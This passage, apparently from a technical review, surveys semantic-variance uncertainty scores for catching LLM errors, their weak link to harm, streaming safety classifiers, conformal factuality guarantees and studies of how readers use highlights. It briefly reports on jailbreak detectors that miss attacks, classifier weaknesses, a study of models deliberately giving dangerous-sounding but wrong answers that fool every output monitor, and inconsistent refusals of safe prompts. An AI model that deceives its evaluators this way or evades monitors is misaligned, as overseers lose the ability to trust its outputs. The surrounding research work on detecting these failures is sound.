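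Wienholt and colleagues didn't rate how harmful each error was. *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, shows why a correctness rating can't replace a harm rating. Experts rated 59 informational answers separately for correctness and for the worst plausible harm to someone who followed them. They found serious correctness problems in two answers but classed neither as a safety concern. Both answers responded to questions that left out necessary information. In one type of problem, the assistant gave reassurance that was valid only for a particular stage of pregnancy, although the user hadn't mentioned the stage. Two answers are far too few to estimate how often errors are harmless.

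Harm can also come from what a model omits. *WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, counted a response as harmful if it contained unsafe advice or an unsafe omission. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% omitted clinically relevant information.

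A score attached to spans can't flag a warning that the model omitted. Comparing complete answers might help if only some samples include the warning, since a two-way entailment test would put answers with and without it in separate clusters. If every sample omits the warning, the samples don't differ on that point, so comparing them can't reveal the omission.

There is little direct evidence that semantic variance prevents harm. The radiology study shows that filtering can make the remaining answers more accurate, but Wienholt and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that prospective studies are still needed to measure the effect on patients. They also note that doctors might rely too heavily on answers that pass the filter.

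### Inconsistent advice in a simulated crisis

Variation may itself be a danger when a model advises on decisions that are hard to reverse. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers sampled 20 recommendations per run at temperature 1 and compared all 190 pairs.

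Their score for a pair is one minus BERTScore, which measures similarity using token embeddings. To interpret it, they first changed some ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They therefore treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

All five models gave recommendations that differed by more than wording alone would explain, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. One of its responses advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. Another called for $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defence systems. This pair scored 0.73. Even at a temperature of 0.2, the OpenAI models varied more than the researchers would expect from texts with similar meanings.

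These models are now old, but the limits of the measure would apply to newer ones too. A crisis may have several reasonable responses, so varied answers aren't necessarily harmful. The scores fell when the prompt described a specific incident, and Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this left fewer reasonable options. The scores also don't show which recommendation is dangerous, since a model that advised the same reckless attack 20 times would score zero.

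Shrivastava and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan on automated mental health care, which found that the safety of models' replies to users was inconsistent. This inconsistency is directly connected to harm because one user may get a safe reply and another an unsafe one, but someone still has to judge which replies are unsafe.

### Refusals and harmful requests

Developers train assistants to be helpful but also to refuse some requests. If a harmful request brings these aims into conflict, a model might refuse in some samples and comply in others. High semantic entropy could then help identify the request as suspicious.

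*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a test of whether the entropy of sampled responses can be used to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test, run on Llama and Qwen models, grouped the responses by their embeddings and then computed the entropy. The detector missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of consistency did better. Consistent, formulaic refusals accounted for 73–97% of the misses.

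These figures warrant caution. The researchers reported that AI agents did at least 95% of the experimental design, coding and writing. The test covered only one version of semantic entropy, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Most of the paper's reviewers rated it a borderline accept.

The basic weakness doesn't depend on those details, however. Suppose all refusals form one meaning cluster and all harmful answers form another:

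| Samples that comply | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that always refuses has the same score as one that always complies. The score detects only variation between responses, so an attack that works every time could go unnoticed. A request that is refused every time could also go unnoticed. That is a miss if the purpose is to identify malicious users, but not if it is to block harmful answers, because the model hasn't produced one.

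Models can also be inconsistent about harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures whether a model answers some wordings of a safe prompt but refuses others, a problem that an overall refusal rate can hide. This test is related to measuring variation between samples, but it changes the prompt instead of the random seed.

Other measures of uncertainty are not consistently related to harm either. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* that weighted token entropy was higher for jailbreaks than for harmless or openly harmful prompts. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), entropy measured inside the model tended to fall on jailbreak prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but rise in Gemma. A detector would need to be set for the direction that indicates harm in each model.

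### Classifiers that read the text as it streams

Content classifiers screen for harm directly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that checks the user's prompt and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. *PGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the answering model's hidden states in the same pass that predicts the next token, so it doesn't need to sample continuations.

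Harm can often be detected from a single response. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. By contrast, nothing in the wording of an invented date distinguishes it from a real one.

Streaming still makes classification harder. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) identifies two extra kinds of error: stopping an answer that would have remained safe, and stopping one only after the user has seen something unsafe. According to *FreoStream* (2026), classifiers that can't see later tokens often block sensitive but harmless text and are less reliable against jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks complete sentences and releases only those that pass. This gives the classifier more context but delays each sentence until it has been checked.

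*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a large test in which the output classifier rarely stopped an answer too late. In 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, the text was already harmful when the classifier stopped it. Another language model judged whether the text was harmful, so some of these judgments may be wrong.

High scores on standard tests may also be misleading. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that nearly all harmful responses in typical datasets are harmful from the first token, so a classifier can score well by judging only the prompt. Such a test reveals little about how well the classifier detects answers that become harmful partway through. Classifiers can also be sensitive to wording. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi audited five production classifiers and found that their default thresholds reject paraphrases of harmless prompts.

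Classifiers that detect harmful content don't check whether it is true. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. These answers fooled every output monitor in the study, but linear probes on the models' activations could detect the dishonesty. If a model invented different false details each time it answered the same request, semantic variance might expose them too.

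The two kinds of detector should therefore respond differently to the same text:

| Text | Semantic variance | Content classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dose that changes between samples | High | Probably no flag |
| Wrong dose repeated in every sample | Low | Probably no flag |
| Accurate instructions that the model knows well | Low | Flag if dangerous |
| Dangerous-sounding instructions with invented details | High if the details change | Probably a flag |

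The best case for combining semantic variance with content classifiers is an assistant that gives advice on subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. One classifier could flag content that is dangerous even when true. Another could be trained to recognise doses, urgent symptoms and other high-stakes subjects, giving the expected-loss calculation a rough estimate of the harm an error would do. Semantic variance would help estimate the chance of error.

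The detectors could also share samples. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer will be. A system that already samples continuations to measure semantic variance could have a content classifier read them too. If three of ten turn harmful, the estimated risk is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The continuations would probably need to be longer than those used to check a name or date, since harm may not be apparent within ten tokens. The studies above test the two approaches separately, so it is unclear how much a combined system would gain.

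## Acting on a flag while text is being generated

Suppose a model is writing "She joined the faculty in 1978" and the year may be a guess. To act before the user reads it, a live system has to:

1. Notice that a span is coming or has just ended. A small program can recognise names, dates and numbers as they appear.
2. Hold back the span's tokens so that the user doesn't see them yet.
3. Compute the score.
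4. Compare it with a threshold.
5. Release the text, mark it, rewrite it, look the fact up or stop.

*ROM* (2026) gives an idea of the times involved. It describes a detector that runs while a model writes and watches for overthinking, where a model goes on reasoning for longer than it needs to. On Qwen3-8B, the detector added 0.108 to 0.162 milliseconds per token, or 0.30–0.42% of each step. A step therefore takes roughly 25 to 55 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds per token, the delays for one span are approximately:

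| Step | Added delay | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a five-token span | 150 ms | The text |
| Score it with a probe | Under 1 ms | Hidden states |
| Score it from token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Sample ten continuations of ten tokens in parallel | 300 ms | A way to continue a partial answer |
| Compare their meanings | 15–260 ms | A comparison model |
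| Look up the fact | 600 ms | A search index |
| Rewrite a 25-token sentence | 750 ms | A way to continue a partial answer |

The comparison times are scaled down from Hoche and colleagues' measurements for twenty answers. The lookup time is the central value in the simulations in *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?* (2026). Checking the threshold, marking the text and stopping take practically no time. Only the probe needs access to the model's internal activations.

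At this speed, sampling alone would make the earlier 500-token answer with 30 spans take 24 seconds to write instead of 15. The user may hardly notice, because reading 500 tokens takes about a minute and a half and the checks only have to stay ahead of the reader. Someone who skips to the end would still have to wait.

The model can also keep writing while the check runs, and the system can go back if the span fails. ROM restores the text up to an earlier point and generates again from there. This wastes the tokens written since that point and can take extra memory. On one of the two models tested, peak memory rose by 546 MiB, mainly because the program had to rebuild part of the model's stored state.

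### Thresholds and false alarms

A developer sets the threshold using answers from the same model, sampled in the same way, whose spans someone has labelled as correct or incorrect. For a false positive rate of 10%, the developer picks the score that only a tenth of the correct spans exceed. With 200 correct spans, the standard error of this rate is about two percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%.

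A rate that sounds low for one span can be high for a whole answer. If an answer has 30 correct spans, each with a 10% chance of a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} = 0.96$$

The average is three false flags per answer, whether or not the flags are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since an obscure subject can raise the score of every span in an answer. The false flags would then be concentrated in fewer answers.

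The chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of spans checked, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. To keep that chance to 10% across 30 correct spans, the false-flag rate for each span would have to be about 0.35%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a hypothesis test and draws on methods for this problem.

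The human check in *SpanUQ* shows how far a sampling score is from that target:

| Flag a claim if this share of the samples that mention it contradict it | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Chance of a false flag among 30 true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 76% | 9.6% | 95% |
| 40% or more | 64% | 4.8% | 77% |
| 60% or more | 55% | 2.6% | 55% |
| 80% or more | 40% | 1.3% | 32% |

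Even the strictest threshold, which misses 60% of the false claims, would put a false flag in about a third of fully correct answers of this length. The right threshold therefore depends on what the system does with a flag. Stopping the answer should require stronger evidence than underlining a claim, because a needless stop deprives the reader of the rest of the answer and a needless underline is only a brief distraction. Both actions should require less evidence where an error could do serious harm.

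### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to whole answers instead of single spans. The developer collects some answers, splits them into claims, gives each claim a confidence score such as its support fraction, and labels it true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims. If a false claim scores 0.7 and the true ones score 0.9 and 0.4, the cutoff must be just above 0.7, which also removes the true claim at 0.4.

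The program then sorts these cutoffs. For *n* answers and an acceptable failure rate α, it takes the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 answers and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th. The system deletes every claim below that cutoff from new answers. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that all the remaining claims are true.

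Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee holds on average over questions. A system could meet a 90% target with 98% on history and 82% on medicine. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. With 99 answers per set, the true success rate varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three points. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the guarantee may no longer hold.

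"True" also means only that a claim passed the developer's check. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows an entailment model to check claims against a reference text, and any mistakes the model makes carry over into the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much text the system deletes, and self-consistent errors could make it delete a lot. In an answer with 15 claims, the samples mostly agree on about 12. In the Qwen3-14B data, 5.8% of such claims were false, so about half of all answers would contain at least one such error if the errors were independent. A 90% target would then require a cutoff strict enough to also remove many true claims on which nearly all the samples agreed.

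A system can apply a fixed cutoff to each claim as the model finishes it, so the method works with streaming. But if the model continues from text the system has changed, its later claims may differ from those in the labelled answers. The developer would then have to collect the labelled answers with the same intervention running.

Deleting claims can also leave gaps in an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters for claims that are coherent together as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the control during sampling, using the claims' factuality scores to decide which completions to allow. The system can abstain if the model gives little or no probability to answers with high scores. The paper reports that this produces more useful output than filtering afterwards, especially when claims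 depend on one another.

### Stopping the answer

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) groups interventions by what they change: the evidence the model receives, its hidden states, its token probabilities, the claims in its answer, or whether it answers at all. Changing whether the model answers is the simplest to carry out.

Obeso and colleagues tested acting on a flag during generation on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of their adapter-based probes scored every token as the model generated it. When any score passed the threshold, the system stopped the model and gave a reply such as "I don't know". The probe was trained on factual labels, so the experiment did not test semantic variance.

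Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted nearly 80% of the questions (76.1%) and got under 30% of those right (27.9%). With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. These are the approximate results per 1,000 questions for all five models:

| Model | Correct, no monitoring | Correct, with stopping | Wrong, no monitoring | Wrong, with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
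| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Stopping generation removed 80–87% of the wrong answers, but also 46–71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues report losing roughly half of the correct answers and call the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and help.

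That judgment depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. For Llama-3.3-70B, stopping gives up 116 correct answers to avoid 454 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.26 points. Wrong answers to medical questions would surely deserve a larger penalty than that, but wrong answers in a trivia game might not.

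The same rule would work badly on long answers. If the system stopped at the first flag and had a false positive rate of 10% per span, only 4% of answers with 30 correct spans would reach the end.

### Looking up and rewriting

A system can instead respond to a flag by checking the fact. An early example is FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5 in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023). The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token's probability is below a threshold, the program searches for documents, adds them to the prompt and has the model rewrite the sentence.

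The draft helps the program decide what to search for, but if it contains the false claim that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore leaves the uncertain words out of the search query or searches for a question they would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

On questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, FLARE got 51.0% right, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start and 28.2% for no search. Most of its advantage over the single search came from using the upcoming sentence as the query, since the model got 48.8% right when the program searched for every draft sentence in full, whatever its token probabilities. On these questions, the uncertainty trigger mainly reduced the number of searches. Accuracy levelled off once the program searched for more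 than 60% of sentences.

Unnecessary searches lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about common sense. A single search at the start reduced it from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy fell when the program ran searches for more than half of the sentences, probably because irrelevant documents distracted the model. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of in-depth explanations.

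The system in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also picks out low-confidence text during generation, then validates it and tries to fix any errors. Both systems rely on the model's confidence in its wording. Semantic variance could help them avoid searches when the model is unsure only of the wording. If the samples were split between 1903 and 1911, they would also provide two specific candidates for the search to check.

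Later work tries to reduce the delay. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that FLARE must write an uncertain draft before it can search. DRAGIN, a 2024 method that uses token entropy, also reacts only after uncertainty appears. Prefetching would start the search earlier. At 30 milliseconds per token, hiding a 600-millisecond search completely would require starting it 20 tokens before the span.

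*When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?* simulated a similar head start by searching while the user's question was still arriving, at three words per second. For 73.9% of questions, at least 80% of a 600-millisecond search could run before the question ended. But the search found the correct evidence for only 21.3% of questions. For the rest, a search counted as ready when its top result stopped changing, whether or not that result was useful.

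Once a system has evidence, it must decide how to repair the text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three options on 916 finished answers with 7,926 claims, of which a verifier marked 3,014 for repair:

| Repair | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| Delete the marked claims | 62.0% |
| Replace them with text from the source where possible | 71.6% |
| Rewrite them, or use source text if that fails | 79.3% |

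The rewriting model proposed 1,686 new versions, of which 913 passed the final check and 773 failed. A system should therefore check a rewrite before releasing it. The table measures how much content survives, so a higher figure doesn't mean the answers are more accurate.

A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) uses conformal methods to match a claim's precision to the model's confidence. If ten sampled continuations give years from 1976 to 1979, they all support "in the late 1970s". A system could release the most specific wording that nearly all the samples support. It could do this without looking anything up, but the vaguer claim could still be wrong.

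Obeso and colleagues saw a similar effect that they hadn't aimed for, though the evidence is only anecdotal. Some models with lightly constrained adapters wrote more cautiously. When asked to name a referee, one gave the wrong name but immediately added that it couldn't confirm the name.

### What readers do with highlights

Marking doubtful text leaves the decision to the reader, so it works only if the marks improve that decision. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers each correct three short pieces of Python code written by Codex, an OpenAI model, with at most ten minutes for each piece. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on low-probability tokens, and once with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

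| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The low-probability highlights did not help programmers. They often marked correct code, and one participant described them as noise. Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The likely-edit highlights were unrealistically good, because they marked tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed in the same code.

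The study gives little reason to think that the likely-edit highlights made programmers less careful with unmarked code. With the highlights, programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. The second figure includes the tokens that most needed fixing. Going by the paper's averages, it would also be about 87% without them.

Some participants said a highlight didn't tell them what to change. Semantic variance could help, because the system has already sampled alternatives. For example, a reader who pointed at 1903 could see that three of ten samples gave 1911.

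A larger study found a clearer problem. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word shaded according to its token probability, and another saw no uncertainty information:

| | No uncertainty shown | Words shaded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67.4% | 73.0% |
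| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The shading raised agreement with right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount, so people trusted the AI more without getting better at spotting its errors. A third group, which saw a confidence figure for each step of the reasoning, searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for the group that saw no uncertainty information. They may have treated the figures as a substitute for checking.

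Other research is more encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which highlighting uncertain tokens reduced over-reliance in information search. It also warns that readers need to know that such marks show uncertainty about tokens, not meaning. Marks based on semantic variance would avoid that confusion, but readers might respond to them differently than to the marks in these studies.

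*HoT* (2025) takes the opposite approach and highlights the facts in a question that support the answer, which helped people check answers faster. The paper also cites an earlier finding that poor highlights make people less accurate, so a detector with many false alarms could do harm even if readers can ignore its marks.

*SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume a system has checked everything it left unmarked. It advises against designs that suggest this, which presumably include green ticks. At the 20% threshold, about one in 17 unmarked claims in Qwen3-14B's answers would be false, and an interface could show that figure next to the answer.
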